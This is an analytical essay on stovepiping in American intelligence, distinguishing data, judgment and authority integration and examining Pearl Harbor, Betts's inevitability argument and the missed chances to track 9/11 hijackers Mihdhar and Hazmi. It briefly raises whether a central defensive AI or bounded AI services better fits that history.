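# Stovepiping in intelligence, and what it shows about integrated defense

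## Stovepipes, warning and the meanings of integration

Stovepiping occurs when information stays inside separate agencies. A report rises from the officer who wrote it to the head of the same agency, like smoke through a stovepipe, but never reaches people in other agencies who need it. As a result, several agencies can have information about parts of a threat without anyone seeing all of it. The term is most familiar as an explanation of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the United States has been trying to join its agencies together since then. During the dispute over Iraq's weapons, the word also came to mean passing raw reports to policymakers before anyone had vetted them.

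### The agencies and why they keep things to themselves

Three American agencies appear most often in this history. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, recruits human sources abroad and analyzes material of every kind. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates crimes inside the United States and looks for spies and terrorists there.

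*Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, recounts the history of the split between foreign intelligence and domestic law enforcement. After the Second World War the government gave foreign intelligence to the new CIA, and J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, guarded the domestic side against rivals. In the 1970s congressional investigators disclosed that the FBI had spied on political figures, including Martin Luther King Jr., and had authorized unlawful wiretaps. The share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the Bureau fell from 84 to 37 percent. After that, strict limits on domestic intelligence seemed to protect citizens as well as hinder investigators.

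Most of the reasons for building stovepipes make sense to the people inside them. The obvious one is protecting sources. Anyone who knows an informant's name can betray him, so intelligence services work on a need-to-know basis, and officers see only what their own tasks require. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center of the Second World War, people in one hut did not know what people in the other huts did, which limited the damage any one leak could do.

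Incentives also discourage sharing. The 9/11 Commission complained, in a passage reprinted by the political quotations website OnTheIssues, that American officials who share secrets improperly risk criminal, civil and administrative sanctions. It also observed that "there are no punishments for not sharing information."

Some stovepipes also came from law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court to approve surveillance of foreign agents inside the United States, and judges read it as covering only surveillance whose "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence. The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could hear about the results but could not direct the collection. In 1994 the department prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, and its intelligence lawyers worried that a judge might find that FBI agents and prosecutors had consulted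 too freely. They tightened the rules for passing on surveillance results, and Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures in July 1995. The barrier became known as "the wall".

Some stovepipes ran inside a single agency. The FBI gave each investigation to one field office, and agents elsewhere were reluctant to work on cases that earned them no credit. Its analysts often depended on personal contacts to see the files they were supposed to analyze. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the Bureau "lacked the ability to know what it knew". Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, explains in *Implementing Change* that there is also a cause unrelated to classification. Any large organization divides its work among specialists, and the better each unit gets at its own part, the less it understands of the others. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "structural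 secrecy".

Separate powers to act underlie these divisions. The CIA director commands the agency's people overseas, the secretary of defense will not let others give orders to soldiers, and the Justice Department decides whether to seek an arrest warrant. Each therefore wants its own intelligence staff to support its duties. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganizing the government, describes many stoves "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own".

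### Three things called integration

The usual remedy for stovepiping is called integration, a word people use for three different things. A man with a weak heart and failing kidneys might see a cardiologist, a kidney specialist and a family doctor, each of whom keeps a file on him. Data integration means combining their notes into one record that all three can read. Judgment integration means the doctors meet and write one diagnosis instead of three. Authority integration means one doctor gains the power to cancel a drug that another has prescribed.

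In government, data integration gives several agencies or analysts access to the same records. Judgment integration replaces several separate assessments with one agreed assessment. Authority integration gives one body the power to order action across agencies. Any of them can exist without the others, and each fails differently. In medicine, for example, doctors may share a patient's record without anyone reading it. A single diagnosis can hide the opinion of the one doctor who was right, and a doctor with power over every prescription can make a mistake that no colleague can stop.

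Each kind of integration requires different evidence. The evidence for data integration is whether a record in one agency's files would have changed what another agency did, and what agencies have since found in shared databases. Judgment integration can be tested by comparing the accuracy of agreed assessments with that of separate ones. Authority integration matters most where the right people had already received the warning but did not act. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence on the other two.

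The 9/11 Commission kept data, judgment and authority further apart than its reputation for urging agencies to "connect the dots" suggests. It rejected a hub-and-spoke design for data and wanted agencies to keep their own databases and make them searchable by others, according to Washington Technology's *Commission calls for decentralized intelligence network* (2004). It also proposed that whoever first writes a report should separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, which removes part of the reason for secrecy. It wanted one center to lead the analysis of terrorism from all sources. That center would have only partial authority over operations, planning and tracking them while the agencies carried them out. The commissioners still thought its most serious disadvantage was that it might "concentrate too much power in one place", and they wanted a law or executive order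 to define the extent of its authority.

They also thought that phrases like "information sharing" described "the symptoms, not the disease". In the cases they had studied, no one was in charge who could draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and follow up on them. The document most often cited in support of sharing data was therefore at least as much an argument for putting someone in charge. Before 2001, a contributor to the CIA's in-house journal had emphasized judgment instead. Writing as if looking back on a future failure, the contributor imagined that the data would be available but that no agency would be set up to analyze them as a whole.

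### Misses, false alarms and the organization chart

A warning system can err by missing a real threat or by raising a false alarm. With the same evidence and skill, analysts can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. An office that sounds the alarm at every hint, for example, will miss few threats but raise many false alarms. Anyone who claims that integration improves warning should therefore explain how it affects both.

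The organization chart alone can decide whether a warning goes out. Zegart borrows an example from two political scientists, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond. An intelligence director has three bureaus with three analysts in each. Every analyst answers one question, whether the terrorist groups in his or her charge are becoming more active, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A bureau chief reports concern if at least two of the three analysts say yes. The director warns the president if at least two of the three chiefs report concern. The analysts see this:

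| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups tied to al Qaeda | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Groups tied to Iran | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaffiliated groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each bureau covers a region, the chief for Region A has three yeses and reports concern. The chiefs for B and C have one each and report nothing, so the president hears nothing. If each bureau instead covers a type of group, the al Qaeda and Iran bureaus have two yeses each, both chiefs report concern, and the director warns the president. In both cases five of the nine analysts said yes, and nobody hid anything. The example doesn't specify whether an attack was coming, so the silence may have been a miss or the warning a false alarm. It also doesn't show which way of organizing the bureaus is better, because if the rows and columns of the table were swapped, the regional bureaus would produce the warning.

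Another of Bendor and Hammond's examples shows that pooling data can give a different answer from pooling conclusions. Bureau A finds that 10 of 50 groups tied to al Qaeda are planning attacks, and none of 10 tied to Iran. Bureau B finds 10 of 10 for al Qaeda and 40 of 50 for Iran. Both bureaus conclude that al Qaeda's affiliates are the likelier attackers. A director who collected only their conclusions would find them unanimous. If she added up the raw counts, she would get 20 of 60 for al Qaeda and 40 of 60 for Iran, and would conclude that Iran's affiliates are likelier to attack.

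Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and the merged table is not automatically the better guide. It correctly shows which kind of group has the larger share planning attacks. But suppose Bureau B covers a more violent part of the world, and the director wants to know which affiliation makes a group more dangerous in a given place. Then the two bureaus were right and the merged count would mislead her. Even after the data are integrated, someone has to work out whether the merged or the separate counts fit the question.

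### Pearl Harbor and the noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of an intelligence failure. Wohlstetter was a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. She asked how Japan could surprise the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 when American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. A lack of intelligence did not explain the surprise. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, as quoted in her New York Sun obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

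Her explanation depends on the difference between signals, the clues that point to the real attack, and noise, the clues that point elsewhere. In 1941 plenty of evidence pointed to a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. The signals stand out now because readers who know about the attack know which clues to look for. At the time the signals were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some, secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the center put them all together.

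Much of that reads like a case for integration, and Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary in 2001, reportedly handed the book out to subordinates. Reorganization can help with scattered files, slow channels and excessive secrecy, but noise is a different problem. An analyst who gains access to every agency's reports also gets the irrelevant ones, and the total may grow faster than the analyst can sort it. The book's foreword describes the danger as "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers whether or not they are the likely ones. A database cannot give its users expectations they lack. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, and even that was not taken as an unambiguous sign that the Philippines were next.

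A later study attributes part of the problem to faulty reasoning. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model of warning and applied it to the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried a good deal of information and that people at the time misread it. They also argue that an unlikely attack may deserve a warning if its consequences are bad enough. Neither point depends on how agencies shared information, though the model benefits from hindsight about which silence mattered.

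### Betts and the failures that remain

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because the main obstacles lie elsewhere, in ambiguous evidence, ambivalent judgment and the atrophy of reforms. An essay on the academic website E-International Relations explains all three. Evidence may be too thin, or so plentiful that it conflicts, and either way people fall back on instinct. Cautious analysts then hedge, which lets a leader choose whichever part of the assessment he prefers. Reforms take time and money, and officials let them lapse when they see no practical benefit. Betts placed the most blame on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

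Some of the best evidence is in Betts's footnotes. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, though the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May, when none came. The false alarm contributed to the later surprise, because the chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and lost his standing to argue with the intelligence officers. He could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Betts also compared the 1973 war with the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. In 1973 officials had disregarded warning signs because they contradicted finished analysis that war was unlikely. A rule that corrected either mistake would have made the other more likely.

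Betts thought the standard remedies also created problems of their own. Treating every threat as the worst case makes people less alert to the real one. Inviting competing views lets a leader choose the convenient one, and leaders who are not experts have trouble judging between experts who disagree. Consolidating agencies solves some problems but creates new ones.

Intelligence failures could be inevitable whether they happened every year or once a century, however, and Betts himself granted that marginal reforms may make error less likely. His argument therefore cannot show that a particular reorganization is a waste. It bears more directly on what a single failure proves. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures happen anyway. If so, investigators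 will find an overlooked clue after every disaster, however the agencies were organized, and finding it does not show that the organization was to blame.

Successful warnings are no easier to judge. Betts cites a fellow scholar's point that an enemy who learns he has lost surprise may call off the attack, which makes a warning that worked look like a false alarm. A high rate of correct forecasts can also hide the most important failures. Betts repeats the story of a retired British Foreign Office researcher who said he had been wrong only twice in denying, every year from 1903 to 1950, that war was coming.

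None of this has slowed the demand for reorganization. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* (2004) covers more than half a century of proposals to rearrange American intelligence, and Zegart quotes Hammond's suspicion that reformers keep returning to structure because it looks easier to fix than anything else. The judge Richard Posner argued in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that people who believe reorganization can make intelligence fail-safe will spend too little on other defenses, such as border control and vaccine stocks. The 9/11 Commission had told Americans not to settle for incremental adjustments, but Betts recommended them in a 2007 book reviewed by the Federation of American Scientists (2007). He recalled that after the Ames case, a decade before the demands for more sharing, overseers had demanded tighter limits on who could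 see intelligence about secret operations. He wrote that centralized and decentralized intelligence each have advantages, but that needing both does not mean it is possible to have both.

Artificial intelligence raises the same dispute in a new form. A government could build a central defensive AI, meaning one AI system, or one centrally run set of them, with broad access to data and broad authority to act against threats. That would combine data, judgment and authority integration. It could instead rely on bounded services, which are AI systems that each do one defined task, such as matching records, and take no action of their own. The history of stovepiping is an obvious argument for the central design if the agencies' separateness caused the failures and joining them up has since improved the defense. The question is whether the American record supports both claims, and for which of the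 three kinds of integration.

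## What the agencies knew before September 11, and whether sharing would have stopped the attacks

The belief that stovepipes let the attacks of September 11 happen rests largely on the cases of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the five hijackers who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. The Joint Inquiry Staff, which investigated for the congressional intelligence committees, reported in 2002 that of the nineteen hijackers, American intelligence had noticed only these two and Hazmi's younger brother Salem before the attacks. The CIA knew in January 2000 that Mihdhar was traveling to a meeting of suspected terrorists and that he had an American visa. The FBI, which had the power to look for him inside the United States, did not start looking until late August 2001.

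### Finding and losing the trail, January to March 2000

In late 1999, NSA analysts studied communications connected to three men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, who were arranging to meet in Malaysia. The sources were among the best the United States had on al Qaeda, Usama Bin Ladin's organization, and officials had linked those sources directly to the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Nobody asked the NSA to identify the men. The agency saw its job as supporting customers such as the CIA and tended to wait for their requests, according to *Three 9/11 Hijackers*, a 2004 staff statement of the 9/11 Commission. The NSA's own database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid's. With the full name, the State Department could have found that its post in Jeddah had issued Hazmi an American visa on almost the same day as Khalid's.

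The CIA did better with Khalid. American officials and friendly foreign services tracked him from Yemen through the United Arab Emirates to Kuala Lumpur, where he landed on January 5, 2000. Along the way, someone photocopied his Saudi passport, which gave his full name, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and contained the American visa.

The CIA could then have nominated Mihdhar for TIPOFF, a State Department watchlist meant to keep terrorists from getting visas and to alert the intelligence agencies when one tried to enter the country. CIA headquarters had reminded its overseas posts in December 1999 to send in names. Many officials received the cables about him and any of them could have acted, but none did.

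The FBI did not get the visa information either. Its director, Louis Freeh, and other FBI leaders were briefed on the Malaysian operation on January 5 and 6. They learned that the CIA was in the lead and had promised to let them know if an FBI angle developed. A suspect's visa to enter the United States would seem to be such an angle. A CIA officer wrote in a January 5 cable that the FBI had received Mihdhar's travel documents, but the Commission's staff concluded that the weight of the evidence was against this.

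An FBI employee on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit tried to pass the information on, drafting a message to the Bureau about the visa. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2006) found that a CIA desk officer told him to hold the message, that nobody sent it later, and that the people involved said they remembered nothing about it.

On January 8 Mihdhar and two companions left Kuala Lumpur for Bangkok. American officials in Bangkok heard too late to meet the flight, and the men disappeared into the city. Officials had learned that one companion was called Alhazmi, but only the NSA had the information to connect that surname to Nawaf. CIA headquarters had searched its own database for the names in the case and found nothing, but it had not asked the NSA to search. The other companion, who was using an alias, was Khallad, an al Qaeda operative who later helped direct the October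 2000 bombing that killed 17 sailors on the USS Cole, an American warship.

The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors on January 14 that officials were still tracking the suspects. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them. Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on January 15.

In early March the American post in Bangkok reported that a man named Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Several people in the Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none of them acted on it. The desk officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, since CIA officers did not follow a case from beginning to end as FBI agents did. One CIA official called his agency's approach a "zone defense", in which officers watched places, and the FBI's "man-to-man".

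By then the two men were living openly in San Diego under their real names. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that from May 2000 they associated with an FBI informant there. The FBI had no reason to ask the informant about them, because nobody had told it who they were.

### Chances to look again in 2001

Mihdhar went home to Yemen in June 2000, so he would have to enter the United States again to take part in the attacks. In early January 2001 the CIA showed two photographs from Kuala Lumpur to a source it shared with the FBI. The source had previously identified Khallad. He did not recognize Mihdhar, but he was 90 percent certain that the other man was Khallad. This linked Mihdhar to a planner of the Cole attack, but the CIA did not resume its search for Mihdhar. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist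 Center, later testified that the FBI had access to the identification from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* draws on records the two men's staff had not seen and concludes that the FBI's main Cole investigators did not know about the identification until after September 11.

Nobody seems to have hidden the identification on purpose. The source spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent did not know his languages. The CIA officer, a friend of the agent, usually did not translate during the short meetings with the source. The agent later received the reports that the CIA sent to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which he could not see.

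In mid-May, as reports of coming attacks surged, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls John, reread the Kuala Lumpur cables with a colleague, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. John concluded that something bad was coming, but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not suggest to his FBI counterparts that the men might be in the United States.

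John's interest led to a meeting in New York on June 11 between the FBI agents investigating the Cole, an FBI analyst called Jane and a CIA analyst called Dave. Jane showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and knew that one of the men was named Khalid al-Mihdhar. The agents asked why anyone had taken the pictures. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that the agents already knew from the embassy bombings. She didn't mention the reports because the NSA had marked them as off limits to criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. Dave knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad, but nobody asked him and he didn't volunteer the information. He later said that a CIA analyst was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

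Mihdhar got a new American visa two days after the meeting. He landed in New York on July 4.

John had also asked an FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Ladin unit, whom the Commission calls Mary, to review the material again in her free time. She started on July 24 and found the visa cable the same day. On August 21 she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi and immediately understood its significance. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4 and that it had no record of Hazmi leaving. Both men were added to TIPOFF on August 24. Mary had relied on existing intelligence, and she had found the crucial cable in the files of the unit that had received it 17 months earlier.

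### The wall and the August search

By late August, the information had reached the FBI from the CIA. Jane took responsibility for the search inside the United States and encountered the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigators.

FBI agents believed the law restricted information sharing more than it did. Attorney General Reno's 1995 procedures regulated how agents could give prosecutors the results of surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and they required agents to share some of that information. The procedures did not apply to exchanges between FBI intelligence agents and FBI criminal investigators.

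The 9/11 Commission traced how officials then turned these rules into a much higher barrier. The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took the FBI's surveillance requests to the FISA court, made itself the only channel to criminal prosecutors. It threatened to stop presenting the requests if it could not control the flow of information to them. The FBI's deputy director, Robert Bryant, warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. Field agents came to believe that they could not share FISA information with colleagues on criminal cases, and then that they could not share any intelligence with them, even if it had not come from FISA surveillance. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that the sharing was not happening.

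On August 28, Jane sent the New York field office a request to find Mihdhar. She wanted the office to start as soon as possible but marked the request "Routine", which gave the recipients 30 days. An agent on the Cole case read it and wanted to join the search. Jane told him he could not because he was a criminal agent, and that he had to destroy his copy because it contained NSA information. He asked her to check with the FBI's national security lawyers, and she reported that only intelligence agents could take part. He replied in an angry email that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

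The agent was right about both the rules and the risk. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because he might have been connected to the Cole bombing. It already had an open criminal case on that attack, so the criminal agents could have looked for him under that case. The NSA had also approved passing its information to the agent. The people who knew most about al Qaeda and had experience finding suspects stayed out of the search because their colleagues misunderstood the rules.

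The job went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism request. He checked New York driver's license and criminal records, and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles.

The wall explains much less of the earlier history, because it concerned the FBI and prosecutors. No version of it stopped the CIA from telling the FBI in January or March 2000 that the two men had visas.

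### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Two other warnings either stayed inside the FBI or left it in weakened form. In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and to two agents in New York about the number of suspicious people attending flight schools in Arizona. He thought Bin Ladin might be sending students to train in civil aviation. He proposed that the FBI list the flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies and seek authority to get visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on his proposals, and no manager at headquarters saw the memo before September 11, although Williams had addressed it to several.

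Williams wrote his memo because he was worried about someone planting explosives on an aircraft, not about suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission did not think that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, though doing so might have made the FBI take Zacarias Moussaoui more seriously.

Moussaoui, a French citizen, began training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota on August 13. He knew little about flying, had none of the usual qualifications, and could not plausibly explain the $32,000 he had in the bank. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent on the case suspected that he planned to hijack an aircraft and wanted to search his laptop.

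FBI headquarters doubted that the agents had probable cause for an ordinary criminal warrant, so the Minneapolis office sought a FISA warrant, which required proof that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power. French officials reported that he had a link to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers decided this was not enough. A supervisor in Minneapolis told a headquarters agent that he wanted to prevent an attack on the World Trade Center by airplane, and the agent replied that this would not happen.

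The missing evidence linking Moussaoui to al Qaeda existed elsewhere. Ahmed Ressam, whom customs officers had caught in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport, was already cooperating with the FBI. When the FBI asked him about Moussaoui after the attacks, he recognized him from the Afghan training camps. British intelligence learned on September 13 that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp and told the Americans the same day. The Commission thought that either fact would have settled the argument over the warrant. No agency had refused to share, and a merged database would not have contained the answer, because nobody had yet asked the question.

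Information about Moussaoui also traveled faster from the FBI to the CIA than within the FBI. CIA director George Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" on August 23. Thomas Pickard, the acting director of the FBI, did not learn that his own bureau had arrested Moussaoui until September 11.

### Rule, habit and decision

Investigators for the Justice Department and the CIA later asked why people had not passed on what they knew. Formal rules were part of the reason. Because of the NSA's markings, Jane did not speak at the June meeting. She also thought the markings required the Cole agent to destroy his copy of her August request, though by then the NSA had approved sharing the information with him.

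Habit explains more of the failure to share information. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General identified five opportunities for the FBI to learn about Mihdhar and Hazmi before the attacks. It attributed the failures between the agencies to the way they used employees on loan, FBI staff who did not understand how the CIA reported information, poor procedures for recording what the CIA had passed on, and field offices that lacked the right equipment. An FBI employee working at the CIA might read a cable there that no one at the FBI had received. The Inspector General also found that systemic problems had significantly affected the Phoenix and Moussaoui matters. In the Moussaoui case, it found no intentional misconduct and thought it unclear whether the agents had probable cause, but it criticized the FBI for not reconsidering a criminal warrant.

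The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that between 50 and 60 people, including FBI and NSA officers on loan to the agency, had read at least one of six cables about the travels of Mihdhar and Hazmi in early 2000. The inspector general blamed excessive workloads, unclear responsibilities and bad management, and concluded that the CIA had no functioning watchlisting program. The information was hardly hidden, but no one had the particular job of acting on it.

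The message about Mihdhar's visa is the exception, because someone decided to hold it. The inspectors could not establish why. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, the chapter on Mihdhar and a fellow hijacker in the Justice Department inspector general's report, begins with the FBI's assertion that it learned only in late August 2001 that the two were al Qaeda operatives who had traveled to the United States. The hold may have been a routine editorial delay that everyone forgot about, or a deliberate choice to keep the FBI out of a CIA operation. A shared database would have corrected a forgotten draft, but reversing a deliberate choice would have required someone with the authority to overrule the CIA.

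### Ten opportunities and one diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission listed ten operational opportunities that the agencies missed. It did not sort them, but a useful way to do so is by what was mainly missing: data, a judgment about what the data meant, or someone with the authority to act.

| Date | Missed opportunity | Mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | CIA does not watchlist Mihdhar or tell the FBI about his visa | Data |
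| January 2000 | CIA makes no plan to follow the men from country to country | Authority |
| March 2000 | CIA does not watchlist Hazmi or tell the FBI about his flight to Los Angeles | Data |
| January 2001 | CIA does not tell the FBI that Khallad was in Kuala Lumpur with Mihdhar | Data |
| May 2001 | CIA official rereads the cables and does not tell the FBI | Data |
| June 2001 | FBI and CIA officials do not give the Cole investigators all they know | Data |
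| August 2001 | FBI does not give the search for the two men enough priority | Judgment and authority |
| August 2001 | FBI headquarters does not see what Moussaoui's training and beliefs suggest | Judgment |
| August 2001 | CIA does not connect reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | Judgment |
| August 2001 | CIA and FBI do not connect the individual cases to the general warnings | Judgment |

Five of the ten entries on the list are about data, and all five concern the same two men. This sorting is rough, because the CIA had the facts in those cases and also failed to use them itself. It could have watchlisted Mihdhar without consulting anyone.

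The case of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who devised the plot, shows that the boundary between agencies sometimes mattered little. In the spring of 2001 the CIA was studying reports about a terrorist planner called Mukhtar. In June it received a report that Mohammed was recruiting people to go to the United States. On August 28 its Bin Ladin unit received a cable reporting that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname. Nobody connected the reports, and responsibility for Mohammed belonged to a CIA branch that tracked fugitives and did no analysis.

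The commissioners had cases like these in mind when they called poor sharing a symptom of a deeper problem, the lack of anyone in charge. They compared the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician. When they asked who had been responsible for the Kuala Lumpur case, James Pavitt, head of the CIA's operations directorate, said that everyone involved had been, with field officers in the lead. Black recalled the case as "considered interesting, but not heavy water yet". The director of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to tell others what to do.

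Tenet could not have ordered all the agencies to act together. He led the intelligence community on paper, but he did not control the other agencies' budgets. In December 1998 he wrote in a memorandum that the country was at war with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The director of the NSA thought the memorandum applied to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

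Something similar happened with the general warnings of 2001. On July 5 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had the CIA brief officials from the immigration service, the aviation regulator, the Coast Guard and other domestic agencies. Several left believing they could tell their superiors but not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration representative asked for a summary she could pass on but never got one. A White House official remembered asking the agencies to do what they could with the information, but nobody told them what steps they could take or asked afterward what they had done.

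The diagnosis fits the winter of 2000 well. The Commission described the last weeks of 1999 and the first days of January 2000, when officials feared attacks on the millennium celebrations, as the one period when the whole government seemed to act together against terrorism. Even the FBI shared information freely, and some of it reached local police and airport managers. But the CIA lost Mihdhar and Hazmi in those same weeks, and the wider sharing did not help because nobody was responsible for the two men.

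A single manager with power over both agencies might have made less difference in August 2001, because that manager would still have needed to think the search for Mihdhar urgent. No one above the level of a deputy section chief at FBI headquarters had a substantive discussion of the search, so the new manager might not have heard about it either. Black had the rank to push the Kuala Lumpur case in 2000, but he thought it was interesting rather than important. Authority helps when the person who has it judges correctly, and in the Commission's own account misjudgments were common at every level. The commissioners meant their proposed national counterterrorism center to supply judgment as well as planning.

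### Hindsight and the failure to adapt

Critics have objected that the two men stand out only because everyone now knows what they did. Richard Posner, in a 2004 review of the Commission's report, argued that its account of missed chances relied heavily on hindsight and that governments find it nearly impossible to prevent a kind of attack that has not happened before. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought that the commissioners had told a tidier story than the evidence supported and had given intelligence officers too little credit for their strategic warnings about al Qaeda. Pillar had an interest in defending his old office, but that does not refute his argument.

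The Commission's staff had expected the objection. They replied that al Qaeda was by all accounts the government's top security priority at the end of 1999 and that these sources were among the best available, both of which an official could have known at the time. That is a good answer for January 2000 but a weaker one for that March, when the alert was over and another cable arrived about a man whose name its readers did not recognize.

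In the summer of 2001 the agencies faced a great deal of the noise that Wohlstetter described. On a single day in May, counterterrorism officials dealt with reported plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. The FBI had about 70 open investigations that it considered related to Bin Ladin, and the TIPOFF watchlist contained some 60,000 names. A cable about a traveler with al Qaeda associates was less remarkable then than it looks today, but the link to Khallad should have set Mihdhar apart. Since January 2001 the CIA had had good evidence that Mihdhar met secretly with Khallad nine months before the Cole bombing, which Khallad went on to help direct. Few of the 60,000 people on the list can have had a tie like that, and it made Mihdhar worth finding even without hindsight.

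In *Spying Blind* (2007), Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot. She argues that they failed each time for the same internal reasons: cultures that resisted sharing and new ways of working, career incentives that rewarded the wrong things, and structures left over from the Cold War. Officials knew about these problems. Zegart counted 340 recommendations for reforming intelligence in a dozen studies between 1991 and 2001, and found that the government had carried out only 35 of them.

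The FBI's record supports her. In 1998 it made national security, including counterterrorism, its top priority, but two years later it still had twice as many agents on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism. New agents spent three days of a 16-week course on counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Before September 11 the Bureau had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States. Dale Watson, who headed its counterterrorism division, wished he had had 500 analysts on the Bin Ladin threat instead of two. In 2001 the FBI supplied about 60 source documents to TIPOFF, roughly as many as Australian intelligence did, while the CIA supplied more than 1,500.

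An FBI in that condition might not have done much with the information about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000. This weakens the simplest case for data integration, which assumes that information only has to reach the right agency. It also limits Zegart's argument. She shows that the government ignored advice, but not that following it would have saved anyone, and some of the 340 recommendations were surely bad.

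### Would sharing have stopped it?

Thomas Kean, the former New Jersey governor who chaired the 9/11 Commission, believed the attacks would not have happened if the agencies had talked to each other. "We were asleep. Opportunities were lost," he said in early 2004 (quoted in OODA Loop, 2004). The Commission was more cautious in print. It did not think it likely that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks, and it wrote that, because the plotters were flexible, nobody can know whether any single step or series of steps would have defeated them.

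Kean's claim and the Commission's do not strictly contradict each other, because Kean's is about everything the agencies could have told each other and the Commission's is about watchlisting alone. That measure looks weak because it would have turned the two men away at the border, and neither was a pilot. Al Qaeda carried on after several other recruits dropped out or failed to get into the United States.

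Following the men would have been more useful than keeping them out of the country. Hani Hanjour, who flew the plane into the Pentagon, joined Hazmi in December 2000. They lived together in Phoenix for several months and then drove to northern Virginia, where they met other hijackers. If FBI agents had been watching Hazmi all that time, they might have found a good part of the plot.

That required a lot to go right, however. If the CIA had told the FBI about the two men in January 2000, the FBI would still have had to open a serious case, find the men in California, watch them for more than a year without losing them, notice the people they met, and understand enough in time to make arrests. If each of these five steps had a 70 percent chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding was about 17 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a commissioner could think each missed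 opportunity was real and still doubt that taking it would have stopped the attacks.

The same arithmetic partly supports Kean. If each of four opportunities had a 17 percent chance of success, the odds that at least one would succeed were slightly better than even. But this assumes that the opportunities were independent, and they were not. The same few people handled the case in 2001 with the same habits and the same mistaken beliefs about the rules, so a mistake that spoiled one opportunity was likely to spoil the next. Kean's claim is more plausible if he meant that the agencies should have worked differently throughout than if he meant that a few more messages would have been enough.

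Sharing would have sped up any arrests in late August. Many FBI witnesses told the 9/11 Commission that agents who found Mihdhar could have done nothing except follow him onto the plane. The Commission disagreed because the FBI could have held him and Hazmi for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case, and their detention alone might have derailed the plan. It thought investigators would still have needed luck as well as skill to find them. Publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might also have disrupted the plot, and that did not depend on the CIA telling the FBI anything.

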